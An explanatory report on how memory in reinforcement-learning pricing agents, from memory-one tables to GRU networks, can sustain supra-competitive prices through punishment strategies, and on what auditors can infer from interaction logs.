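# How Memory in Recurrent Policies Sustains Coordination Between Agents, and How to Detect It in Interaction Logs

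## Repeated games, policies with memory, and what a log records

In a repeated game, the same agents face the same one-period decision many times and can react to what happened before. Two petrol stations that set their prices every morning are playing a repeated game, as are two pricing programs that reset theirs every few minutes. Repetition changes the incentives because a price cut that wins customers today may cost the firm money tomorrow if the rival's next price depends on it.

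Firms now leave much of this pricing to software that learns from experience. In simulations, programs that train separately, each rewarded only for its own profit, often settle on prices well above the competitive level without exchanging messages. One explanation is that each program remembers what its rival did and sets its next price accordingly, so undercutting leads to a period of low prices that wipes out the gain. To test this explanation, a researcher needs a market with a known competitive price, and must find out what information each program can use to set its price and what records of its behaviour survive.

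### The standard test market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set up the small simulated market that most later experiments borrow. Two firms sell similar products. In each period both choose a price at the same moment, and customers divide between product 1, product 2 and buying nothing. The logit demand formula gives firm 1's share of them:

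q₁ = e^((a₁ − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + e^((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

Here p is a price, a₁ and a₂ are the qualities of the two products, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ measures how different the products seem to customers (as μ approaches zero, they become perfect substitutes). Firm 1 earns (p₁ − c)q₁, where c is the cost of one more unit. The usual values are a₁ = a₂ = 2, c = 1, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25.

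With these numbers, the one-period game has a Nash equilibrium at a price of about 1.473 for each firm, meaning that neither can raise its profit by changing its price alone. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.925, the monopoly price. Each firm earns about 0.223 a period at the Nash price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. But the monopoly price is not an equilibrium in a single round, because a firm whose rival charges 1.925 does best by cutting its own price to about 1.66, which raises its profit to about 0.41 and lowers the rival's to about 0.20.

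An outcome is supra-competitive when the agents earn more than in the one-period Nash equilibrium. Whether it can last depends partly on the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. Calvano and colleagues use 0.95, so a profit ten periods away counts for about 60 per cent of the same profit today. Their agents choose from a grid of 15 prices, from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price.

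Researchers still use this market because they can compute both benchmarks exactly, which is rarely possible for a real market, where costs are private and demand changes. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), for example, uses language models as the sellers.

### The collusion index

To compare outcomes, researchers place them on a scale where 0 is the one-period Nash level and 1 the joint monopoly level. They do this in two ways:

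- from prices: (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)
- from profits: (average profit per firm − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223)

The price and profit indices differ between the Nash and monopoly prices because profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and flattens near the monopoly price. If both firms charge the midpoint, about 1.70, the price index is 0.5. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) point out in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* that the profit index is then 0.70.

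Eschenbaum and Meylahn report an average index of 0.65 at a discount factor of 0.95, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, report 0.668 for the same kind of learner. The similar figures don't amount to a replication, because Eschenbaum and Meylahn calculate the index from profits, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculate it from prices. Steady, equal prices would have to be roughly 1.68 to produce the first figure and roughly 1.77 to produce the second.

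A small positive profit index is also weak evidence of coordination, because two firms that charge the nearest available price above Nash on the original grid already score about 0.12. Calvano and colleagues found that the index fell as the number of firms rose, from 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

### Learning by trial and error

The programs in these experiments work without the demand formula and use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that have earned high rewards. In Q-learning, the simplest common version, the program keeps a table with one entry for every combination of situation and price. Each entry estimates the discounted profit that follows from charging that price in that situation. After every period, the program moves the entry it just used part of the way towards the profit it earned plus the discounted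 value of the highest entry for the new situation. Because the table starts out wrong, the program must sometimes explore by charging a random price that looks inferior. Exploration is frequent at first and fades towards zero. It reduces the firm's profit and also disrupts the rival's learning, because it changes the profit the rival earns from a given price. Training therefore takes hundreds of thousands of periods or more. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) replaces the table with neural networks and finds that some runs reach high prices faster.

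A pricing program's policy is the rule that turns a situation into a price, and its learning algorithm revises that rule. A frozen policy is a trained policy with learning and exploration switched off.

### What a policy can condition on

A policy that doesn't take history as input draws its price from the same distribution whatever happened last period. Bandit algorithms work this way. They keep a running estimate of what each price earns and don't take the rival's past prices as input. While a bandit is still learning, however, those prices affect its choices indirectly, because its estimates shift with past profits, which depend on what the rival charged. Freezing the policy stops these updates and so removes the indirect effect.

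A memory-one policy chooses a firm's price based on last period's joint action, meaning the prices both firms set. With 15 possible prices per firm, there are 225 joint actions, so the policy is a list of 225 prices, one for each joint action. This is the baseline in Calvano and colleagues' experiments.

A fixed-window policy conditions on the last k joint actions. *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (Zai and Berry, 2026) uses such windows for simulated wireless providers that compete over shared radio frequencies. The number of possible windows grows exponentially with k. The 15-price duopoly has 50,625 possible two-period windows and about 11.4 million three-period ones, which is too many to learn usefully with a lookup table.

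A recurrent policy is a network that carries a hidden state, a vector of numbers summarising the history so far, and updates it with each observation. It has no fixed window, so an undercut fifty periods ago can still affect today's price if training has produced an update rule that preserves some trace of it. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) describes the general form, a "state-adjustment rule" that combines the previous state with the latest prices. A memory-one policy is the special case in which the rule discards the previous state. Networks with attention, including language models, can also use distant observations. They keep as much of the past record as fits and compute at each step how much weight to give each observation.

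These categories describe the information a policy can use, which may be more than it does use. A recurrent network may end up charging a constant price, and a memory-one policy may ignore its rival's last price. The categories still limit what a log can contain. If an agent charges 1.80 after one pair of last-period prices and 1.55 after the same pair on another occasion, a frozen, deterministic memory-one policy cannot have produced both prices. The cause must be a longer memory, an input missing from the log, randomness, or a change of policy between the two dates.

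### High prices and collusion

Harrington defines collusion as firms using strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the supra-competitive outcome and punish it for departing. High prices alone do not meet this definition. For example, if firms lobby a government into imposing a price floor, customers pay more, but the firms are not colluding in this sense because no firm's price depends on the threat of a rival's response.

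Learning algorithms are a less contrived example. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, ran several bandit algorithms against each other. Most converged to the Nash price or close to it. Prices stayed high when all the sellers used UCB (upper confidence bound), which picks the price with the highest plausible profit. These sellers do not condition on past prices, so they cannot be running a reward-and-punishment scheme. When sellers used different algorithms, prices quickly fell to the Nash level.

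Some economists, including Bichler and colleagues, define algorithmic collusion by its outcome because the high price is what harms customers. That definition is reasonable for measuring harm, but an auditor has good reasons to distinguish prices held up by punishment from prices that stay high because neither program properly tried a lower one. One reason is that they call for different remedies. When the programs haven't properly tried lower prices, a better-designed competitor can undercut them and profit, which may fix the problem without intervention. The same competitor would find undercutting unprofitable if the programs punished it. A rule against conditioning on rivals' prices would address the punishment but have no effect on bandit algorithms.

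They also leave different evidence. A high price is visible on-path, that is, while the agents follow their policies undisturbed. Punishment is off-path, so it appears only after a deviation, which is a one-sided departure from the established pattern, such as an undercut. Two agents that coordinate perfectly never deviate, so their log may contain no punishment, the behaviour that defines collusion. Even when prices drop after a deviation, the drop may not be what deters undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute that it is for the standard Q-learning agents. In this report, "collusion" means a supra-competitive outcome sustained by strategies that reward keeping to it and punish leaving it, and a high price alone is called supra-competitive.

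### What a log may hold

An interaction log is the time-ordered record of what the agents did, together with whatever else someone chose to store.

| Item | In a pricing log | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Each firm's price, in order | Nothing can be tested |
| Inputs | Costs, stock, day of the week, rivals' prices as the policy received them | A shared cost rise looks like one firm following another |
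| Payoffs | Units sold and profit | No basis for estimating what another price would have earned |
| Action probabilities | The chance of each price, including those not charged | No sound way to reweight the record |
| Exploration flags | Whether a price was a random trial | A random price cut passes for a deliberate one |
| Model version | Which policy was in force | Two different policies get analysed as one |

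Interpreting a log can require the agents' inputs as well as their actions. Harrington gives the example of a firm that repeatedly raises its price and a rival that soon matches each increase. The rival may be accepting an invitation to collude, or both firms may buy from the same wholesaler, whose price went up. Both explanations produce the same price series, so only a record of costs can distinguish them.

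Action probabilities are the item firms are least likely to have kept. They come from off-policy evaluation, which uses data from the deployed policy to estimate how a different policy would have performed. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual data as a context, an action, a reward, and the known probability of each action in that context. A reward observed for a price that had a one-in-ten chance of being chosen then counts ten times. The method assumes that the reward depends only on the context and the action. This assumption can fail when sellers have memory, because demand at a given price also depends on the rival's price, which may be a response to something that happened several periods earlier. The context has to include that history for the estimate to be reliable.

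Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, base an audit on a transcript that records, for each round, the price posted, the demand observed, and the distribution from which the algorithm drew the price. They acknowledge that exact distributions are often unavailable and suggest pooling prices from a period when the policy changed little. Pooling may be adequate for estimating forgone profit, but it is poorly suited to detecting memory because it averages over the different histories whose effects the auditor wants to compare.

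In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) list evidence an investigator might collect after an incident. They note that a network's internal activations and the assembled text given to a language model exist only briefly and are rarely stored. The same is true of a recurrent policy's hidden state. An auditor can rebuild it by replaying the inputs through the network, but only with the exact version that was running and an unbroken record back to a known starting state. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also warn that the provider may update the model without notice, after which the same inputs may no longer give the same outputs.

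### Three levels of access

An auditor who has only the log sees one path through the policy. Eschenbaum and Meylahn stress that a price history does not show how the policy would have responded in situations that never arose. Random price cuts made during exploration help, because they are small experiments recorded in the log, but if a firm trained its policy elsewhere and deployed it frozen, its log will contain none.

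At the next level, the auditor can also query the frozen policy, for example by supplying a history in which the rival undercut and recording the price that follows. In the standard market, 225 queries per firm fully describe a memory-one policy. A policy with a three-period window needs 11.4 million, and no complete list exists for a recurrent policy, so the auditor must choose which histories to try. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should at least include the ability to query the trained system, because this yields concrete evidence about that specific system. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prefer data logged in deployment, because real inputs are numerous and may differ from any that a regulator thinks to simulate, and because a firm could hide collusive behaviour from the test, as Volkswagen did with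 its emissions. The auditor also needs proof that the policy under test is the one that set the prices.

An auditor with full access also has the code and training data. Nothing comparable exists for human managers, and Harrington bases a legal proposal on this difference, because a program's strategy is in principle observable. An expert can read a Q-table entry by entry and write down the policy, but can learn far less about how a neural network will price from its code and weights. The auditor soon has to return to running the network on chosen inputs, but can now also inspect its hidden state as it runs, or retrain the agents to see whether the same outcome returns.

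The wider auditing literature uses the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box inconsistently to describe levels of access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), black-box access includes designing and submitting inputs, so an auditor who has only a log has less than black-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, however, class deployment logs as grey-box evidence.

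## How memory of past actions can make high prices stable

Suppose both firms in the standard market charge the monopoly price of 1.925, and neither firm's policy takes past prices as input. Firm 1 can cut its price to about 1.66 and raise its profit for the period from 0.3375 to 0.4117. Firm 2 will keep charging 1.925 whatever firm 1 does, so firm 1 can undercut it in every period, and repeating the game does not make undercutting less attractive.

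The same argument applies to any repeated game. Modica (2025) explains in *notes for repeated games* that if a rival's future play doesn't depend on what a firm does today, the firm's best action today is the one that earns most today. When this is true of both firms, each must charge the best reply to the other's price, and in the standard market only the Nash price of 1.473 meets this condition. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove a version of this for "naive collusion", in which every firm charges the high price whatever happened before. It is an equilibrium only if the high price was already a one-period Nash equilibrium. The UCB bandits in Bichler and colleagues' experiments don't contradict this, because they could have earned more by undercutting and so were not in equilibrium.

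Memory doesn't keep prices high if both firms know when the game will end. In the last period there is no future profit to protect, so both charge 1.473 whatever came before. Behaviour in the second-to-last period therefore can't affect the last-period price, so both charge 1.473 then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note an exception for games with several one-period equilibria, where players can choose among them at the end based on earlier behaviour. The backward reasoning requires a known last period. If the market might close after any period, the discount factor can include the probability that it stays open.

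### When undercutting stops paying

Once a rival's price depends on the past, an undercut has a cost as well as a gain. A firm will keep to the high price if

profit from the best undercut − profit from the high price ≤ δ × (V_keep − V_punish)

Here δ is the discount factor. V_keep is the firm's discounted profit from next period onwards if it keeps the high price now, and V_punish is the same quantity if it undercuts. If the rival ignores history, the two values are equal, so the right-hand side is zero and any profitable undercut violates the condition.

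*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) gives the full condition, called subgame perfection. Each firm's policy must be a best reply after every possible history, including in the middle of a punishment. Otherwise a firm might threaten a price war that it would not want to fight. To verify the condition, it is enough to check departures that last one period, after which the firm returns to its policy.

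The simplest punishment is the grim trigger. Both firms charge 1.925 until somebody departs from it, then charge 1.473 for ever. The best undercut gains 0.4117 − 0.3375 = 0.0742. From the next period on, the firm loses 0.3375 − 0.2229 = 0.1146 in every period, and that stream is worth 0.1146 × δ/(1 − δ) today. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

δ = (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) = 0.0742 / 0.1888 ≈ 0.39

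At the usual discount factor of 0.95, the loss is about 2.18, or 29 times the gain. The threat is also credible, because when one firm charges 1.473, the other's best reply is to charge 1.473 too, so neither gains by abandoning the punishment on its own.

A grim trigger works poorly when firms make mistakes, because one accidental price cut ends the high prices permanently. A milder rule punishes for one period and then returns to 1.925. Game theorists call its two-action version Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. Under this rule, the undercutting firm loses 0.1146 only once, in the next period, so undercutting brings no net gain if 0.0742 ≤ δ × 0.1146. This raises the threshold for δ to about 0.65. At δ = 0.95, the discounted loss is only about one and a half times the gain.

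Both rules fit in a memory-one policy, shown here with tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last price:

| Last period's prices | Grim trigger | One-period punishment | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1.925 | 1.925 | 1.925 | 1.925 |
| Both 1.473 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 1.473 |
| Any other pair | 1.473 | 1.473 | The rival's last price |

On a 15-price grid that contains both prices, the grim trigger differs from the one-period punishment in only one of the 225 entries, the one that determines whether a price war ever ends.

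Tit-for-tat is the best known of the three strategies and the least suitable here. It depends only on the rival's previous price, so it responds the same way to an undercut as to retaliation for its own undercut. If both firms use it and firm 1 cuts its price once, firm 2 copies the cut in the next period while firm 1 returns to the high price. Firm 1 then copies firm 2's low price, and the firms continue taking turns charging the low price indefinitely.

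*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works out how high the discount factor must be to sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, a two-action game in which defecting corresponds to undercutting. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. The discount factor must be at least 1/2 for the grim trigger and at least 2/3 for tit-for-tat. The tit-for-tat threshold is set by the temptation to defect every other period, which at a discount factor of 0.6 earns a discounted total of 7.81, compared with 7.5 for steady cooperation.

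Even with a discount factor above 2/3, two tit-for-tat players are not in a subgame perfect equilibrium. After a lone defection, the victim could restore cooperation immediately by ignoring it, and a player patient enough to cooperate would prefer that to retaliating. Cooperating and retaliating are both optimal only at exactly 2/3. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, therefore leave tit-for-tat off their list of symmetric memory-one policies that are consistent with their own Q-values: always defecting, the grim trigger and Pavlov. Whether Pavlov qualifies depends on the payoffs. In Garrido-Merchán's game, their formula gives a threshold of (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

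Tit-for-tat is also weaker at sustaining the monopoly price of 1.925 when firms can choose among many prices. Joint profit peaks at that price, so a very small cut barely changes it, and the firm that cuts gains almost exactly what its rival loses. If the firm then returns to 1.925, it loses about the same amount in the next period, when the rival copies the cut. The cut is still profitable because later profit is discounted. If firms can choose any price, tit-for-tat therefore cannot sustain 1.925 at any discount factor below 1.

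### Punishing a firm that abandons the punishment

A price war below the Nash price would reduce profits more and so deter price cuts more strongly. But each firm would then have a reason to leave the war early by raising its price to its best reply.

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that firms can be kept in a punishment by restarting it whenever the punished firm deviates. Abreu used this idea to construct simple penal codes, which have one path of play for normal times and one punishment path for each player, so n players need n + 1 paths. If a player departs from any of these paths, everyone moves to the start of that player's punishment path, so a large undercut and a small one get the same response. Abreu proved that simple penal codes can produce any path of play that a subgame perfect equilibrium can produce, so more elaborate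 strategies are unnecessary.

In the duopoly, let both firms respond to an undercut by charging 1, their cost, for one period before returning to 1.925. They earn nothing during the punishment, so the undercutting firm loses 0.3375 instead of 0.1146. Two conditions now have to hold:

- At the high price, undercutting gains 0.0742 and costs δ × 0.3375, so δ must be at least 0.22.
- During the punishment, a firm could charge about 1.32 and earn about 0.069 instead of zero. That restarts the punishment and again costs δ × 0.3375, so δ must be at least 0.20.

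The first condition is stricter, and a discount factor of 0.22 is enough to meet it. That is well below the grim trigger's 0.39, even though the price war lasts one period instead of forever. The rule still depends only on last period's prices, with "both 1" replacing "both 1.473" in the table. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2010) reproduces Abreu's statement of the principle that collusion is limited by how severe a punishment the firms can credibly threaten.

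The price grid in the standard simulations limits how severe punishment can be. The lowest price in Calvano and colleagues' grid is about 1.43, and one period of punishment at that price lowers the threshold only from 0.65 to about 0.55. Adding lower prices to the grid allows harsher punishments.

Abreu's result assumes that firms move simultaneously. *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2004) gives examples in which players move in sequence within a period and the response has to depend on what the deviator did as well as who deviated. Sellers that can see and respond to each other's prices within a period may be closer to that case.

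### What longer memory adds

One period of memory can sustain the monopoly price at a discount factor of 0.22, but a longer memory can also help firms count periods of punishment. Suppose the firms want to punish for two periods at 1.473. A memory-one policy sees "both 1.473" after each period, so it can't tell whether the first or the second has just ended, whereas a policy that looks back two periods can.

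| Response to an undercut of 1.925 | Discount factor needed | Past periods it must see |
|---|---|---|
| One period at 1.473 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 1.473, then 1.70, then back to 1.925 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Two periods at 1.473 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Three periods at 1.473 | 0.41 | 3 |
| 1.473 for ever | 0.39 | 1 |
| One period at cost, restarted if a firm leaves it | 0.22 | 1 |

The strategy in the second row avoids the counting problem because both firms can infer from the intermediate price of 1.70 how far the punishment has progressed. Chica and colleagues describe a family of such "increasing" strategies, in which firms drop to the Nash price after a deviation and then raise prices in steps. A gradual return to high prices in a log is therefore compatible with a policy that sees only one past period.

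In theory, an extreme version of the same trick makes longer memory unnecessary. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009), in *Repeated games with one-memory*, prove that sufficiently patient players need only one period of memory if their action sets are rich enough, as when a price can be any number in a range. Mailath and Olszewski (2008), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, explain that this is because players can encode the whole history in a single action. They could do this in the last decimal places of a price, for example. A trial-and-error learner seems unlikely to discover such a code, though, and having only 15 prices leaves little room for one.

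Longer memory also helps sellers tell a new undercut from a price that belongs to the established pattern. This is easy when the pattern is a constant 1.925, because any other price is a departure. Mailath and Olszewski consider a pattern in which two players take turns defecting while the other cooperates, as if sellers took turns charging the low price. Each player is then supposed to defect half the time. With a three-period memory, the players can lose track of a punishment, because a few well-chosen actions make the recent record look like ordinary turn-taking again. A player who foresees this has less to fear from deviating, so the turn-taking is no longer stable. Mailath and Olszewski solve this by adding regularly spaced announcement dates, on which the players choose an agreed combination of actions only if nobody has deviated since the previous date. A memory that reaches back to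 the previous date is then long enough.

The case for memory is strongest when firms can't see each other's actions clearly. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members choose how much to sell and observe only the market price. A low price may mean that somebody sold too much or that demand was weak. Whenever the price falls below a trigger level, the firms compete for a fixed number of periods and then return to the cartel's quantities. In equilibrium nobody cheats, but price wars still break out when demand is weak enough. If the firms stopped responding to low prices, cheating would become profitable.

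The duopoly gives a feel for the cost. Let both firms see the same alarm, which goes off after every undercut and also, by mistake, in a share α of periods when nobody undercut. With a one-period punishment at 1.473 the condition becomes

0.0742 ≤ δ(1 − α) × 0.1146 / (1 + δα)

With no false alarms, this gives the earlier threshold of 0.65. The threshold rises to about 0.78 with 10 per cent false alarms and about 0.97 with 20 per cent, which is above the 0.95 used in most simulations. At 0.95 with 20 per cent false alarms, a two-period punishment still deters undercutting and leaves each firm with a discounted average profit of about 0.307. A permanent punishment also deters it, but the first false alarm ends the high prices, and the average falls to 0.247, not far above the Nash profit. False alarms therefore favour the shortest punishment that still deters undercutting, and the ability to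 count periods is useful because it lets a firm end the punishment on time. A longer memory also allows a firm to wait for several suspicious periods before it reacts.

The firms' own errors have a similar effect. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) reviews work that uses memories of two or more periods to design strategies that survive actions played by mistake. But a very long memory can be a problem when each firm sees a slightly different signal. If one firm thinks an undercut occurred and the other doesn't, firms whose policies have unlimited memory may never agree again. If memory is bounded, the disputed period eventually stops affecting their actions. Mailath and Olszewski cite results by Mailath and Morris showing that strict equilibria with bounded recall survive small differences of this kind,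 while those with unbounded recall typically do not.

### Strategies as small machines

Counting rules and triggers are easier to compare when written as finite automata. An automaton has a finite set of states, a starting state, an output rule that gives the action in each state, and a transition rule that gives the next state from the current state and the latest actions. The grim trigger has two states, "normal" and "punish", and never leaves "punish" once it enters. The one-period punishment also has two states, but it returns to "normal" once both firms have charged the punishment price. A punishment of L periods needs L + 1 states.

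A recurrent policy has the same structure, except that its hidden state replaces the automaton's state and training sets the transition rule. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) distinguishes finite recall, which corresponds to a fixed window, from finite memory, which gives a player a finite number of states, even a few of which can preserve a signal from the distant past.

The "punish" state is never used while nobody deviates, so a player who values simplicity even slightly would delete it and lose the deterrent. Abreu and Rubinstein modelled players who prefer fewer states whenever profits are equal, and found that this preference rules out many of the usual equilibrium payoffs. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2010) recovers those payoffs in two-player games with a penalty on memory that shrinks towards zero and players who can randomise. Neither model describes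 gradient training, but the same concern applies there, because a learner has no reason to maintain a response that it never uses in undisturbed play.

Once a rival's automaton is known and fixed, finding the best reply is a single-agent problem, as Garrido-Merchán shows. The rival's state becomes the state of the environment, and ordinary dynamic programming solves it. Take a rival that uses the one-period punishment, and let H and L be the states in which it is about to charge 1.925 and 1.473. The values of the two states are

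V(H) = max{ 0.3375 + δV(H), 0.4117 + δV(L) }

V(L) = 0.2229 + δV(H)

The first option in V(H) is to match the high price, and the second is to undercut it. In state L, the firm's best reply is also to charge 1.473, which returns the rival to state H. At a discount factor of 0.95, matching the high price is worth 6.750 and undercutting once is worth 6.715, so the firm keeps its price high. At 0.5, matching is worth 0.675, but undercutting every second period is worth more, about 0.698.

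If each of n − 1 rivals has k states, the problem of finding the best reply has k^(n−1) states. A recurrent rival has no short list of states, so the best reply has to be approximated, for example by training a new agent against the rival's frozen policy. Both the exact calculation and the approximation assume that the rival has stopped learning. A rival that is still updating its policy may respond differently to the same undercut next time.

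### What the folk theorem leaves open

The thresholds above are particular cases of a general result called the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin proved the version with discounting. For two players, every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than their minimax payoff can be achieved in some subgame perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold them. *Bounded memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2016) shows that finite memory is enough to achieve such payoffs approximately, for any number of players.

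The duopoly has a very wide range of possible equilibria. If firms can charge any price down to cost, the minimax profit is about 0.069, less than a third of the Nash profit. Patient firms could therefore be in equilibrium at monopoly prices, at Nash prices, at an unequal split, or in a permanent price war that leaves both worse off than ordinary competition. Even with only three prices (Nash, midpoint and monopoly), Eschenbaum and Meylahn count 101 equilibria across the range of discount factors. Play mostly ends at the monopoly price in 25 of them, at the midpoint in 48 and at the Nash price in 28. In 27 of those 28, a grim trigger also protects a higher price, which the firms would keep charging if they started there.

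So we can't infer much about the price two agents charge from the fact that they reached an equilibrium. Mailath and Olszewski write that "the folk theorem is not positive economics." It describes which outcomes incentives allow, without predicting which of them will occur. Garrido-Merchán concludes that, in experiments, the discount factor and the policy's memory determine which outcomes are possible before the learning algorithm has any influence. Comparing a recurrent agent with one that has no access to history therefore means comparing two sets of possible equilibria as well as two ways of learning.

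Learning agents can also earn much less than punishment strategies could sustain. At a discount factor of 0.5, a grim trigger could hold the monopoly price, and a one-period punishment could hold the midpoint price of 1.70, which requires a discount factor of only about 0.21. Yet at 0.5, Eschenbaum and Meylahn's Q-learning agents had an average profit index of just 0.23, about what two firms would score by pricing one or two grid steps above Nash. The average was 0.34 at 0.7 and 0.57 at 0.9. These agents evidently benefit from more patience than the theory requires, perhaps because a larger penalty is easier to detect amid the noise of training.

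Starting conditions also matter. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a Q-learner playing against a copy of itself moves from always defecting to the Pavlov strategy if its initial estimates are optimistic enough and its learning rate and exploration are small. Chica and colleagues start every estimate at zero and show that, with some positive probability, firms settle permanently on the high price because none of them tried undercutting it during exploration. Their lower bound on that probability is at most about 1 in 50,000 for two firms with 15 prices. They present it as proof that lock-in can happen and don't estimate how often it does. By the same argument, firms can also lock in at the competitive price.

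In Chica and colleagues' example, the high price lasts even though the firms have learned no punishment, so the incentive condition does not explain why it lasts. Sivachandran and Paleja instead assume that colluding Q-learners have implicitly learned a simple penal code, and from this they derive a minimum difference between a policy's behaviour after cooperation and after a deviation. They describe the penal code as a modelling assumption motivated by Calvano and colleagues' simulations. Whether trained policies satisfy the incentive condition has to be tested with experiments that force a deviation.

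## How a recurrent network stores the rival's history and learns to use it

A programmer can write the states and transitions of a punishment automaton by hand, but a recurrent network starts with random weights. Training has to adjust them so that the hidden state changes when a rival undercuts and the network lowers its price in response. A very small network can hold the necessary memory. Whether it learns to use that memory is less certain, and depends on the learning rule and the opponents it faces.

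### The recurrent update and its gates

At the start of period t, the network receives an input vector xₜ, such as the prices both firms charged in period t − 1. The simplest recurrent network combines it with the previous hidden state, hₜ₋₁:

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

W and U are matrices of weights, b is a vector of constants, and tanh maps every entry into the range from −1 to 1. An output layer converts hₜ into a probability for each possible price. Training changes W, U and b. Freezing the policy fixes them, but the hidden state keeps changing with each observation, so a frozen recurrent policy can still retaliate.

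This network rewrites its whole hidden state every period, and the trace of an old undercut usually fades as it passes through U and tanh again and again. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014, can leave parts of the state alone:

zₜ = σ(W_z xₜ + U_z hₜ₋₁ + b_z)

rₜ = σ(W_r xₜ + U_r hₜ₋₁ + b_r)

cₜ = tanh(W_c xₜ + U_c (rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b_c)

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ cₜ

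Here σ squeezes each entry into the range from 0 to 1, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and each line has its own weights and constants. The vector cₜ is a candidate for the new state. The update gate zₜ sets how much of the candidate to use: where an entry of zₜ is 0 the old value stays, and where it is 1 the candidate replaces it. The reset gate rₜ sets how much of the old state enters the candidate. (Some software swaps the roles of zₜ and 1 − zₜ.)

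Both gates depend on the previous state as well as the latest prices, so the same price cut can change the hidden state a great deal in one situation and hardly at all in another.

### A punishment timer in one number

A single number is enough to time a price war. Suppose both firms in the standard market keep a state sₜ that follows this rule:

sₜ = 1 if either firm undercut in period t − 1, and 0.8 × sₜ₋₁ otherwise

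Each firm charges 1.473 while sₜ is above 0.5 and 1.925 otherwise. After an undercut in period 0, sₜ is 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and 0.41 in periods 1 to 5, so prices are low in periods 1 to 4 and return to 1.925 in period 5. One entry of a GRU's hidden state can approximate sₜ, with an update gate of 0.2 and a candidate of 0 in ordinary periods, and both close to 1 after an undercut.

At a discount factor of 0.95, the four low-price periods cost the undercutting firm about 0.404 in discounted profit, more than five times the 0.0742 it gained. The decay factor sets how long the punishment lasts, which is two periods at 0.7 and seven at 0.9. Each extra period of punishment requires another state in an automaton but only a different weight in the network.

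Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built a similar running memory into agents that play grid-world games. In a game where two players collect coloured coins, taking a coin of the other player's colour counts as −1, and the agent keeps a discounted sum of these offences. A discount factor closer to 1 makes the agent forget more slowly. Eccles and colleagues describe the choice of discount factor as a balance between being provocable and forgiving.

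The agents' memory is a sum, so repeated offences also build up. With a decay factor of 0.8, a single offence takes four periods to fall below 0.5, while the total after a long run of offences is close to 5 and takes eleven. Eccles and colleagues rewarded their agents for matching the other player's conduct, so the experiment shows what such a memory does once an agent has it. A pricing network rewarded only for its own profit would have to learn to form that memory.

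### Telling an undercut from a punishment

The timer above has a flaw if "undercut" means any price below 1.925. Both firms charge 1.473 during the punishment, which resets the state to 1 every period, so the intended four-period punishment never ends and becomes a grim trigger.

To avoid this, the network has to track the phase of play. One solution is to let a low price reset the state only if the state was at or below 0.5, which means that the firms were supposed to be charging 1.925:

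| Period | State if any low price resets it | State if only an unexpected low price resets it | Prices under the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | One firm undercuts |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Both 1.473 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | Both 1.473 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.64 | Both 1.473 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.512 | Both 1.473 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.41 | Both 1.925 |

The second rule works only while both firms are in the same phase. Suppose one network has a decay factor of 0.79 instead of 0.80. Its state in period 4 is 0.493, so it returns to 1.925 one period early, while its rival is still charging 1.473, and treats that price as a new undercut. The rival then makes the same mistake about the first firm. At least one firm charges the low price in every period until period 20, when the two timers happen to run out together. Nothing makes separately trained networks share a decay factor, so we should expect long, irregular price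 wars between them unless training has corrected the mismatch.

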